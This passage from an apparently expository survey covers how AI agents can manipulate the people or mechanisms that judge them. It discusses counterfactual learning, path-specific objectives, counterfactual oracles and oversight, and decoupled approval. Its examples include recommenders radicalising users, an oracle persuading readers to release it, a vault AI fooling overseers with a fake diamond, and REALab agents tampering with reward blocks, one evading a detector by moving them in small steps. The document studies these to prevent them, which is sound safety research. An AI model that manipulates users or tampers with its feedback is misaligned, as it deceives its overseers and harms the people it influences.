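The first factor on the right, the likelihood, describes what a user with given intentions would say in the circumstances, including whatever the agent has just done. In the gridworld, an agent that knows the user's corrections are trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers the right objects. If the gridworld also contained a source the agent knew to be untrustworthy, the agent would ignore that source.

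This works only if the likelihood is correct. Suppose the agent initially thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and its likelihood assumes that users name the object they want 90% of the time. If the user says "rocks", the agent becomes 90% confident in rocks. But if the agent had first talked the user into saying so, the answer would be no evidence of what the user wants, and the agent's confidence should have stayed at 50%. An agent whose likelihood leaves out persuasion will reach 90% anyway. If it also learns from experience that persuasion produces this answer, and rocks are easier to collect, it again has an incentive to persuade the user to say "rocks".

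The designers have to supply the likelihood, because the agent never observes the intended reward function and so can't learn from experience how the user's answers relate to it. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people make mistakes but are more likely to choose an action the better it serves their goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that feedback the agent has tampered with may not fit this assumption at all. A counterfactual agent avoids the problem because it predicts feedback, which it can observe, instead of intentions. It does require people to respond to events in the same way in the real and hypothetical histories, which is a weaker but still substantial requirement.

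There may not be one intended reward function to learn for someone like Bob. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has one "true reward function", and they cite results showing that in general nobody can infer a person's biases from behaviour alone. If that is right, the designers would have to decide whether Bob's later enthusiasm is a change in his preferences or a mistake, and build that decision into the likelihood.

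### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues generalise the counterfactual reward function to any part of the world that an agent should not use as a means. They call such a part "delicate" if it is both subtle (it is hard to specify a reward for it) and manipulable (deliberately acting on it can easily do harm). A person's political opinions are an example, because hardly anyone would trust a developer to specify which opinions to reward. A market price can be another, because deliberately moving it may be illegal.

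Their method divides the state of the world into a delicate part, $Z$, and a robust part, $S$, that the agent may freely use. The agent chooses its action $a$ to maximise the expected value of

$$\mathcal U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

which is the total reward if it takes action $a$ now and follows the policy $\pi$ afterwards, while the delicate part develops as it would have under a default action $\bar a$. The agent still gets credit for what it achieves through the robust part. It gets none for what it achieves by changing $Z$, because the calculation replaces the real $Z$ with the default one.

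The paper illustrates this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way. When the person's position is treated as the delicate state, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing the person would then gain it nothing, so it takes the long way.

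If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, since the path is now clear. Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barged the person into the river by accident. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43 because it took the short way after these accidents. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. It is less welcome when the accident has changed a person's mind, since the agent would then exploit opinions that it should not have caused.

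How serious this is depends on how the developers estimate the default $Z$. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways, the best of which is to simulate how the delicate state would develop from now on under a trusted policy. Developers who can't do that can use a rule for how the state tends to change, or hold it fixed at its present value. Suppose a random action has just converted Bob. If the developers hold his tastes fixed, the agent will keep showing him conspiracy content. If they simulate his tastes under a policy of doing nothing, they will find that he recovers after one step, and the agent will soon stop showing it.

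### Bob under the natural-shifts objective

The natural-shifts objective of Carroll and colleagues averages the scores of a person's possible selves, weighted by how probable each would be if the system did nothing. It differs from a fixed evaluator if Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the start. A fixed evaluator keeps him one. Under the natural-shifts objective, his starting preferences count only at the first step, because he would have lost them by the second if the system had done nothing. Over ten steps, the totals are:

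| Policy | Scored by Bob's initial preferences | Scored by natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy content throughout | 1,000 | −800 |
| Do nothing throughout | −1,000 | −10 |
| Show it once, then do nothing | −800 | 190 |

Under the natural-shifts objective, Bob therefore escapes lock-in, but one step late, because the best policy shows him conspiracy content one last time while his starting preferences still count. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, that delay is an influence incentive, since every best policy changes how Bob's preferences develop. The objective also fails to protect Derek. He would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so the system pushes him into poetry.

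Their constrained real-time objective rules out even the short delay in Bob's recovery. It scores each step by the preferences the person really has then, but allows only policies under which those preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system:

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi)=P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Bob then gets no conspiracy content and recovers after one step. The constraint covers side effects as well as deliberate influence, because it restricts what happens to the person, not only what the agent can gain from it. But it may leave the agent very little to do. In most of the cases Carroll and colleagues examine, the only optimal policy is to do nothing.

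### Choosing the baseline

Small changes to the baseline can reverse the results. In the gridworld, the user corrects the settings only when the agent arrives. If the baseline were standing still, which looks at least as harmless as walking to the user, the user would reward rocks forever, and the counterfactual agent would gather rocks. In the career example, the mother's answer determines the correct career only because Armstrong and colleagues made visiting her the baseline. If the baseline were visiting the father, his answer would determine it instead, and the construction would be just as uninfluenceable.

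For many deployed systems, it isn't clear what would count as doing nothing. A news feed has to show something. Carroll and colleagues take ordinary news as the default in one of their examples and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues use random recommendations as the baseline policy in a simulation. A chatbot could not answer, but its user might then ask a friend or another chatbot, and the user's resulting opinions might depend on which they asked.

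The example with ordinary news also shows how a counterfactual evaluator can hide damage. Readers enjoy clickbait at first but lose trust in a system that serves it. If the system had shown them ordinary news, they would still trust it, and the natural-shifts objective scores every item by the judgment they would have had in that case. The highest-scoring policy is therefore to serve clickbait forever. The real readers' loss of trust never lowers the score, because it would not have happened under the baseline.

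Even a clear baseline can be a bad guide, since people left alone don't always develop well. Suppose Bob has a chance $p$ of being a conspiracy theorist at some step even if the system does nothing, perhaps because of his friends. With the same rewards as before, the natural-shifts objective gives $200p-100$ for showing him conspiracy content at that step and $10-110p$ for doing nothing. Showing it scores higher once $p$ exceeds about 35%. The system would then show it even to a Bob who had resisted his friends, because the formula averages over the preferences he might have developed instead of using his actual ones.

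### What experiments can't identify

Developers who choose a baseline must still predict what it would have led to. They could run it on one group of users and compare them with another group, and a later section discusses how much such comparisons can reveal about people's preferences. Comparisons between groups can't provide everything that path-specific objectives require.

Suppose a recommender suggests videos to Bob. The videos he has already watched affect his next click directly, because he won't watch the same one twice, and indirectly, by changing his opinions. To score the recommender without crediting it for the change in his opinions, developers would have to know how Bob would click if he had watched these videos but still held the opinions of someone who hadn't. No real user is in that position, so Farquhar and colleagues concede that, apart from effects over a single step,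 experiments can't identify the quantity their agent is supposed to maximise. Developers can calculate that quantity in a simulation, or estimate it in reality with further assumptions about how people work.

A model can fill this gap in a way that defeats the purpose. Conspiracy videos might give Bob both a taste for conspiracy theories and familiarity with the people in them. The two always appear together in the data, so a model that attributes his clicks to familiarity fits as well as one that attributes them to taste. If the developers reset only his taste, the familiarity model will still predict many clicks after conspiracy videos. The recommender will then still have an incentive to show them, as if the causal diagram had a path through Bob's taste, although it has none.

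*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a related problem in ordinary preference data. Users' aims affect both the prompts they write and the answers they prefer. The data therefore contain few examples of helpfulness-minded users judging answers to prompts that such users rarely write, and developers can't learn those preferences directly from the data. A baseline policy raises the same problem, because if Bob had never seen the conspiracy content, he would also have asked the system for different things.

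### Corrections, interrogation and teaching

Even with a perfect forecast, a counterfactual agent will ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the baseline, as Everitt and colleagues note. This is a serious weakness because people often correct a system after seeing it do something wrong. If a robot breaks a vase while fetching diamonds and its owner tells it to be careful with vases, it will ignore the instruction if a robot following the baseline would have stood by the owner and broken no vases. A direct learner would treat the instruction as evidence about vases, although it too can dismiss a good correction if its likelihood is wrong.

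Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the counterfactual design with the agent that ignores future changes to its own settings. The combined agent would not resist changes to its learning process, so if the counterfactual caused trouble, the user could regain control by switching it off and having the agent follow the current settings instead. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. To avoid this, designers have to define many details in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

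Uninfluenceable learning also leaves the agent with a reason to learn more about the user's preferences. A counterfactual agent gains by discovering what the user would have said under the baseline, and a direct learner gains by discovering what the user intends. This is usually welcome because it leads the agent to ask before acting. But neither design limits how the agent gets its answers, and Everitt and colleagues mention that it could use forceful interrogation. The definition of uninfluenceable learning doesn't forbid this, because the interrogation would not be an attempt to change the answer.

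The designs also fail to reward, or even forbid, much useful influence. Under the natural-shifts objective, a tutor who interests a pupil in geometry is scored by the preferences the pupil would have had if he had stayed bored by it. A chatbot that helps Charlie question his unhealthy thoughts a year earlier than he otherwise would have gets no credit for that year. The constrained objective is stricter and forbids such help, because the help changes how Charlie's preferences develop.

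Path-specific objectives are more flexible here, because the designers choose which parts of a person are delicate. The designers could protect a pupil's political opinions while rewarding the tutor for what the pupil learns. But a good history lesson changes both, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a difficult ethical choice.

### Harm without an incentive

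An agent with no incentive to change people may change them anyway. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the recommender simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built. In it, neural networks recommend ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. Every so often, copies of the best recommenders replace the worst. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, since there is nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service.

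Over 100 runs, removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. The three ways of estimating the default preferences gave similar results, though the simulated baseline policy did slightly better. So the method can require little extra training time when the developers can simulate the users, as they could here.

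The preferences still drifted. An accurate recommender learns what each user likes and shows them more of it, which strengthens that preference whether or not the recommender gains from the change. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because these beliefs already withstand pressure from many directions, but they know of no way to prove stability for any real system. They add that a recommender can radicalise a user just by serving his present tastes well, if the articles he finds most interesting happen to be the ones that would radicalise him.

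## Arguments for and against hypothetical or isolated people as judges

A recommender that radicalises Bob by serving his present tastes can still get good scores from Bob, who might score the articles differently if he knew where they were leading him. Several proposals therefore use a judge the agent never interacts with. This could be an imaginary, better-informed version of Bob, or a real person whom the developers keep apart from the agent.

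### Ideal advisors

In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about Lonnie's body and situation and reasons without error. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, and Railton argues that this makes them good for Lonnie. Philosophers call this an ideal-advisor theory because it defines a person's good by the advice of an improved version of that person. If Lonnie-Plus scored an AI agent, the agent couldn't raise its score by persuading Lonnie to crave more milk.

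David Sobel objected in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single advisor could know enough. The advisor has to compare all the lives a person might lead, such as the life of an Amish man who doesn't know what the rest of society offers. Someone who knows the alternatives can no longer experience not knowing them. The advisor might live the lives one at a time, forget each before starting the next, and recall them all at the end, but Sobel saw little reason to trust the judgment of someone who had done this. He also worried that the advisor might think the ordinary person would be better off dead, just as some people would rather die than live with severe brain damage.

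This last fear may have more to do with human psychology than with ideal advisors. People feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain, so an advisor who imagined returning to ignorance might exaggerate how bad it would be. Designers could also replace the single advisor with many improved versions of a person, each educated differently, who vote and bargain. *Against utilitarianism*, a discussion of Sobel's argument, suggests that we might not need advisors at all. If we could explain why information changes people's desires, for example because it introduces them to new kinds of fun or intimacy, we could consult that explanation directly.

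Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) questions the advisor's authority. Information changes people, so a Lonnie who had absorbed every fact about every possible life might have a very different character, and it is unclear why his approval should settle what is good for the actual Lonnie. Bob's case is worse, because full information would include vivid knowledge of the conspiracy videos. If the videos convert people who watch them, the ideal Bob may be a conspiracy theorist too. The designers would have to specify which kinds of learning improve Bob and which corrupt him, but they wanted an ideal judge because they couldn't answer such questions.

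*On the limits of idealized values* lists circularity, indeterminacy and passivity among the problems with these theories. It concludes that people can choose how much authority to give hypothetical judges, but expresses doubt that any of them provides a privileged standard.

### Extrapolated volition

Everyone uses a mild form of this reasoning. The Arbital encyclopedia entry *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a friend who asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that instead, because you think your friend would have asked for it if they had known there was no orange juice.

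Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies the idea to the human species. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a superintelligent AI would do what people now alive would want if they knew everything it knew, thought as fast as it did, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. It would act on these wishes only to the extent that most of the improved people agreed. Nearly all of them might object to the AI turning them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings.

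Nobody can interview this improved humanity, so the AI has to predict what it would say, and any error in the prediction becomes an error in the AI's goal. Arbital therefore presents the idea as a target for developers who are already confident they can align an AI perfectly.

### From one imaginary person to a chain of real ones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "indirect normativity" to mean specifying how to find out what is good instead of specifying what is good. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, for instance, the utility of a possible world is how good a person would judge it after ideal reflection.

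The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). The designers scan one person's brain and use the data to define a mathematical model of that person. They also define an imaginary computer with unlimited power. The agent tries to maximise the number that the modelled person would produce after working with this computer for as long as he liked. He could create colleagues and spend centuries on philosophy. He could also define the number by a calculation about our world, so that the agent would raise it by acting well here.

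The discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation* explains that the agent would not need to run any of this. It would reason about the likely result, much as we can be fairly sure that the modelled person would not reward torture. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate solution, but he believed it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

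A later version, by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, replaces the imaginary room with something closer to ordinary life. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, wanted to train AI systems to report what they know. An appendix explains how honest answers to fairly simple questions could define a goal:

1. The AI predicts many possible futures. Each contains people to whom you might hand over your decisions, usually yourself tomorrow.
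2. You ask the AI what happened to these people and choose your favourite. If one version of you has eaten and another has missed a meal, you would probably choose the one who has eaten.
3. The AI predicts whom that person would choose in turn, and repeats this many times.
4. The AI takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

Each person judges only the near future, but the last person in the sequence may have learned enough to evaluate the distant future. Meanwhile, the AI keeps people safe and gathers resources for them to use later. *How is ARC planning to use ELK* describes the aim as giving people time and safety to work out what they want, without replacing their deliberation. The plan assumes that it is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while the AI pursues complicated projects.

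An AI scored by future people might still find it easier to make them easy to please than to serve them well. Christiano and colleagues separate the person evaluating a future from the people living in it. Someone in one possible future judges a different one by asking the AI what it predicts will happen there, so making the inhabitants easy to please does not improve the score. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this judge may have different preferences from the inhabitants. The judge may also favour their own future over better ones.

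### The counterfactual oracle

Nobody can check a prediction about a judge who never exists. The counterfactual oracle deals with this by making the hypothetical situation happen occasionally. An oracle here is an AI that can only answer questions, and Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worry in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that a capable one would choose answers that persuade its readers to release it.

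Suppose someone asks what a company's share price, $F$, will be in three months, and the oracle answers $o$. A random device then has a 1% chance of erasing the answer. If it doesn't, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. If it does, nobody ever reads the answer, but an automated system keeps a hidden copy, waits for the real price and gives the reward:

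$$R=-I_E(F-o)^2$$

Here $I_E$ is 1 when the device erases the answer and 0 otherwise. The average squared error is smallest when $o$ is the expected price, so the best answer is $\mathbb E(F\mid E)$, the price to expect if nobody reads the forecast. An answer gets no reward for manipulating people, because they read it only when its reward is already zero.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, each company earns its basic profit. If people do read it, the company earns 70% of its basic profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For a company with a basic profit of 6, it forecasts 6, and publication raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle scored on published forecasts could forecast 10.5 and be exactly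 right, since $0.7\times6+0.6\times10.5=10.5$, but only because its own forecast had raised the profit. The counterfactual oracle is somewhat less accurate about the real world, but it has no incentive to influence what happens there.

At an erasure rate of 1%, an average of one in 100 questions produces a scored answer. The chance of getting no scored answers from 100 questions is 37%, and a 95% chance of getting at least one requires 299 questions. A model that needed 1,000 scored answers would have to answer about 100,000 questions, and people would lose about 1,000 answers they had wanted to read. More frequent erasure would speed up learning but make the oracle less useful.

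Some questions can never produce a scored answer, however many people ask:

| Question | What happens after an erasure | Can the system score the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| What will this share cost in three months? | The system looks up the price | Yes |
| Will this treatment work? | Doctors may or may not try the treatment | Only if they try it |
| How will a panel rate this plan after studying it for a month? | The panel studies the plan without seeing the forecast | Yes |
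| What will happen after people read your answer? | Nobody reads the answer | Never |
| What new plan should we follow, if only following it would show whether it works? | Nobody learns what the plan is | Never |

When an oracle's answer is erased, people also must not put the question to a second oracle. The first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people act on the second one's answer. The same problem arises if two companies run oracles independently. When one company's device erases an answer, people may still read the other's, so each oracle learns from a world the other has influenced. If each device independently erases 1% of answers, both erase their answers to the same question only once in 10,000 questions. The companies could restore the 1% rate by sharing a random device.

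Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, shows that the design also works with a model that has no reward function and only predicts the next item in a sequence. Still, the training does not guarantee safety. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, the benefit depends on whether the model ignores the consequences of its answers, which depends on the chosen counterfactual and how the model represents it internally. A model that learned to forecast accurately in general, instead of forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answers, might still steer its readers.

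### Counterfactual oversight

The third question in the table asks for a judgment instead of a fact. Christiano's counterfactual oversight uses such judgments to supervise an AI system. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that erasing an answer amounts to choosing it as a training example after the model has produced it, and that counterfactual oversight does the same with predictions of a person's judgment.

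In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a system consults a person before acting with a probability of, say, 0.001%. Whether or not it consults the person, it predicts what they would say if asked and acts on the prediction. A system that made a million decisions a day would need about ten consultations a day. The person could spend hours on a choice that the system made in a second, and a group could take the person's place.

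Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* derives a guarantee from choosing at random which decisions people judge. If the system can't predict which decisions will be judged, those decisions can't differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on them should behave well on the others too. This works for common mistakes but not for rare disasters. If one decision in a million were disastrous, the system above would cause about one disaster a day, but its overseers would judge a disastrous decision only about once every 270 years.

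The random choice doesn't isolate the overseer either. He lives in the world the system acts on, and the 99.999% of decisions he never judges may still change his views. The designers could instead ask for the judgment of someone who had never encountered the system. Arbital mentions a similar possibility, in which a strong predictor forecasts what a man would say if he had been trained as an overseer. But nobody can check that prediction, because nobody consults him.

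### What the judge understands and sees

Isolated judges may not understand what they are judging. For example, deciding whether an alien form of life matters morally may require ideas that nobody has yet. The chain of successors is meant to answer this objection, because each person can learn a little more than the last. Christiano and colleagues admit that small errors at each step could lead the chain astray, but reply that people already run this risk whenever they make choices that affect who they will become. This reply is only partly right, because in ordinary life nobody searches a huge number of possible futures for the one a person would like best. Such a search tends to find futures whose faults that person can't see.

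What the agent shows an isolated judge can mislead him, just as it can mislead a paid rater. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People choose among its plans by watching predicted video of the results, and a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake may look perfect. The obvious remedy, training the AI to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, may fail if people can check the answers only in easy cases. The AI may then learn to report what a person would believe after watching the video, because that is the right answer in all of those cases. An isolated judge is in some ways worse off here than a user, because he can't visit the vault.

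Designers could restrict what the agent tells the judge. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. A five-bit oracle has 32 possible messages. But two such oracles have 1,024 possible combinations, and together they might produce a dangerous message if people read both answers before scoring either. Short messages also give the judge very little information about a complicated outcome.

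The modelled person in Christiano's 2012 proposal receives no message from the agent, but he might use his unlimited computer to simulate it, and the simulated agent's behaviour could then influence him. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, one participant replies that the person should avoid running the agent, as he should any other dangerous program. This would protect him at first, but he may eventually have to work out how the agent would respond to the number he defines.

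### Faulty models and strange conditions

The agent may have the wrong model of its judge. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) discusses attempts to define a person as the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour. If the whole universe has a short description, that program may essentially be a description of the universe, and we would learn nothing from it about the person in particular.

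Even a correct definition can be useless to the agent. A participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* imagines replacing the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. An unlimited computer could recover the data by trying every possibility, so the definition would pick out the same person, but a real agent couldn't use it to tell whether that person would approve of torture. Christiano replied that the agent could ask people, or use their understanding of one another. The participant doubted that people could answer the agent's questions when they don't know how to define torture formally. The 2021 version involves predicting people in nearly ordinary circumstances, which should at least be easier.

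Arbital points out that a system that predicts its overseer badly will make mistakes the overseer would have caught, but those mistakes won't come from having different preferences. This distinction matters when developers try to repair the system, though a bad prediction can harm a user as much as different preferences can.

Isolation may distort the judge's opinions. Another participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* imagined kidnapping someone and shutting him in a box for life to decide whether to cure another man's cancer. After ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that an unlimited computer would let the modelled person create pleasant surroundings and company. But he added that the person would soon realise he was hypothetical, and might then change his mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Others feared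 that the person would become absorbed in pleasures, or fail to keep a society of simulated colleagues from drifting away from his values.

People living ordinary lives avoid some of these dangers, but other people can manipulate them. Christiano and colleagues imagine a man who watches a ten-second advertisement and, five years later, devotes himself to making paperclips and finds nothing wrong with his reasoning. They tentatively suggest considering all the advertisements he might have seen and would not have minded seeing. In nearly all of those cases he never comes to love paperclips, so the AI can discount the version of him who does.

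They also describe a case in which this remedy fails. Suppose that most unfamiliar mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad. Ordinary air would then be the exception, and the AI would discount anyone who stayed sane by breathing it. Because of this case, they would favour conditions like those to which humans have adapted. They would not favour whatever happens by default, because the default may include other manipulators. That possibility is also a good reason to distrust a baseline in which the AI does nothing.

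### The moral status of simulated judges

If accurate prediction requires a detailed simulation of the judge, the simulation might be conscious. The designers would then have created a person and made him work on their problem, perhaps for centuries. The simulated judge could create more people in turn. One participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* argues that no moral person would simulate Earth-like worlds if this meant creating terrible suffering, so the judge might refuse to do research that the designers were counting on.

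The usual reply is that the agent can reason about the judge without simulating him, just as we can predict a friend's answer without creating a copy of the friend. This is convincing for rough predictions but less so for exact ones. Others note that, in practice, finding the answer might require running the simulation and use enormous resources. Simulated people might also far outnumber real ones. If they matter, giving everyone equal weight could lead an AI to neglect real people, but giving simulated people less weight would be hard to justify. A modelled judge might also be selfish and define the agent's goal to benefit himself.

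### Panels of real people

Real panels avoid this moral problem, and developers could set one up today. They would recruit people who had no contact with the agent or its users, choose completed interactions at random, and pay the panel to study each one for an hour. The panel's scores would become the reward. Companies that use paid raters already do something similar, though their raters usually have less time and are less isolated.

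The agent would then gain nothing directly by converting Bob. A panel with access to his history could see that he had no interest in conspiracy theories in January and watched little else by June. The panel would also have more time to catch errors than the hurried evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study. The developers could test whether the agent's own account was misleading the judges by giving it to one panel, giving an independent investigator's account to another, and comparing the scores.

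If each case took an hour, a panel of nine would need 90 person-hours to judge ten decisions out of a million, so the developers would still need a reward model for the rest, and the agent could exploit that model's mistakes. The panel also couldn't wait decades to see how an interaction turned out, or grow wiser over centuries like the judges in the thought experiments.

The panel would also lack Lonnie-Plus's claim to speak for Lonnie, because Lonnie-Plus is an improved version of Lonnie himself, while the panelists are strangers to Derek. They might decide that Derek should keep away from poetry because they consider it a poor career, and it isn't obvious that their opinion should count against his own ambition. The developers could ask them to judge by Derek's values instead, but would then have to decide which of his values to show the panel.

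The panel would be only partly isolated, because its members would read the news, talk to friends and perhaps use the same chatbot at home. Replacing them regularly would make it harder for the agent to influence particular judges, but the new members would come from a public that the agent might already have influenced.

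## Experiments that judge a different action from the one carried out

Developers who can't isolate their judges from an agent can instead change what they ask the judges to evaluate. A counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that nobody has read, but nobody can undo an action that an agent has carried out. The agent can still carry out one action and learn from a judgment of another. If it chooses the two independently, an action that corrupts the judge doesn't automatically raise its own score.

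### How decoupled approval works

Imagine an agent that describes each action to a supervisor, waits for a score and only then acts. If the action corrupts the supervisor's judgment, it does so too late to affect the score. But the agent would have to stop and wait for a person at every step. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a way to get a similar benefit without the waiting. At each step:

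1. The agent observes the current state, $s$.
2. It draws an action $a$ from its policy and carries it out.
3. It draws another action $k$, the query, from the same policy, independently of $a$.
4. The supervisor scores $k$ as something to do in state $s$. This score, $\delta(s,k)$, covers the long-term consequences of $k$ as well as the immediate ones.
5. The agent receives the score, which $a$ may have corrupted by then, and makes $k$ more or less likely in future. It learns nothing from $a$.

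Because the score already covers the long term, the agent maximises it one step at a time, without adding up later scores.

Let $w$ stand for the numbers that define the policy $\pi_w$, and $\tilde d$ for the score the agent receives. The policy-gradient version of the method changes $w$ by the rule

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(k\mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The gradient term is the direction in which $k$ becomes more likely, and a higher score moves the policy further in that direction.

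Now suppose that the action carried out adds some amount $c$ to the score, and that this amount would be the same whichever action the question was about. The average change is then proportional to

$$\mathbb E[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(k\mid s)]+\mathbb E[c]\;\mathbb E[\nabla_w\log\pi_w(k\mid s)].$$

The right-hand term is zero. The probabilities of all the actions must add up to one, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. If every query earned the same score, these changes would cancel on average, leaving the policy unchanged. Only differences between scores change the policy on average, and a bonus applied to every query creates none. The bonus separates out like this because $a$ and $k$ are independent. In ordinary training they are the same action, so whenever the agent is learning about tampering, the score includes the bonus for tampering. Large bonuses still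 make individual updates noisier, because the changes cancel only on average.

### A worked example

An example in the paper's appendix has two actions, which we can call work and tampering. Work has a true approval of 1. Tampering has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives. Under ordinary training, tampering scores 10 and work scores 1, so the agent learns to tamper. With independent queries, and a policy that picks each action half the time, the scores are:

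| Action carried out | Score when the question is about work | Score when the question is about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

Work now averages one point more, however often the agent tampers, because if it tampers with probability $p$, the averages are $1+10p$ and $10p$.

If tampering instead adds 10 only to answers about tampering, the scores in the second row become 1 and 10, so work averages 1 and tampering averages 5. The agent then learns to tamper, even though it still chooses its queries independently. The proof therefore depends on the bonus being the same for every question. Uesato and colleagues call actions that break this condition "self-aggrandizing" and concede that the condition is too strong for many real settings.

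Some protection remains even then. Tampering averages $10p$ and work averages 1, so an agent that starts out tampering less than 10% of the time will tend to learn to work. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee of this kind holds more generally if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough.

This distinction matters a lot when the judge is a person. A chatbot that puts a user in a good mood may raise all of that user's ratings by a similar amount, which would cancel out, but changing what the user likes raises some ratings and lowers others. Suppose a system shows Bob conspiracy content with probability $p$, and he answers each question in whatever state the last action left him. The average scores and the threshold of about 35% are then the same as under the natural-shifts objective when Bob's friends might have converted him. The system learns to leave Bob alone if $p$ starts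 below that threshold and to convert him if it starts above. Decoupling would therefore protect him from a new system that rarely showed him such content, but not from one that had already learned to show it often.

Independent draws can also fail. Uesato and colleagues built a version of the method on Q-learning, and it often learned to tamper even when the bonus was the same for every question. While the policy favours tampering, the agent both tampers more and asks about tampering more, so over the whole of training, questions about tampering tend to coincide with bonuses. Making larger updates for actions that the policy rarely asks about corrects this. In 100 runs of the two-action example, the corrected version preferred work on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs, the uncorrected version did so in 15, and Q-learning on approval of the action carried out did so in none.

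### Tampering in a simulated world

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a 3D simulation for testing whether agents tamper with their feedback. Most simulators send the reward to the agent through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can alter. REALab instead stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can pick up. Moving one block changes the next reading, and moving the other changes every reading after that.

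In the main task, small apples worth 1 lie around a large room, and an apple worth 10 lies behind a door that unlocks when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should gather the small ones first. For the supervisor, Uesato and colleagues used a neural network that had learned the task from secure rewards, and they did not train it to penalise tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

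| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same rewards, minus a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action carried out (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
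| Secure rewards that bypass the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate was presumably accidental. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval matched that rate, but most of the fall from 78% came from switching to approval that the agent maximised one step at a time. Agents trained on approval of their own actions did not go looking for blocks, but they picked up or threw those they passed while gathering apples. Decoupling removed much of this behaviour. With policy gradients, it is unclear whether decoupling improved the score, because the two training runs for each agent could differ by nearly a point.

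The penalty for detected tampering failed. The detector caught every tampering episode of an ordinary agent that it hadn't seen before, but an agent trained against it learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

Decoupling isn't always necessary. In another task, the researchers trained the supervisor to disapprove of tampering, and agents trained on approval of their own actions tampered in only 1% of episodes, no more often than the decoupled agents. Decoupling seems to matter most when the supervisor doesn't recognise tampering and the agent's normal route takes it past a chance to tamper. In 1,000 small, randomly generated problems designed to make tampering highly rewarding, the decoupled policy-gradient agent reached 80% of its supervisor's score in every problem, while the ordinary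 approval agent did so in 35%.

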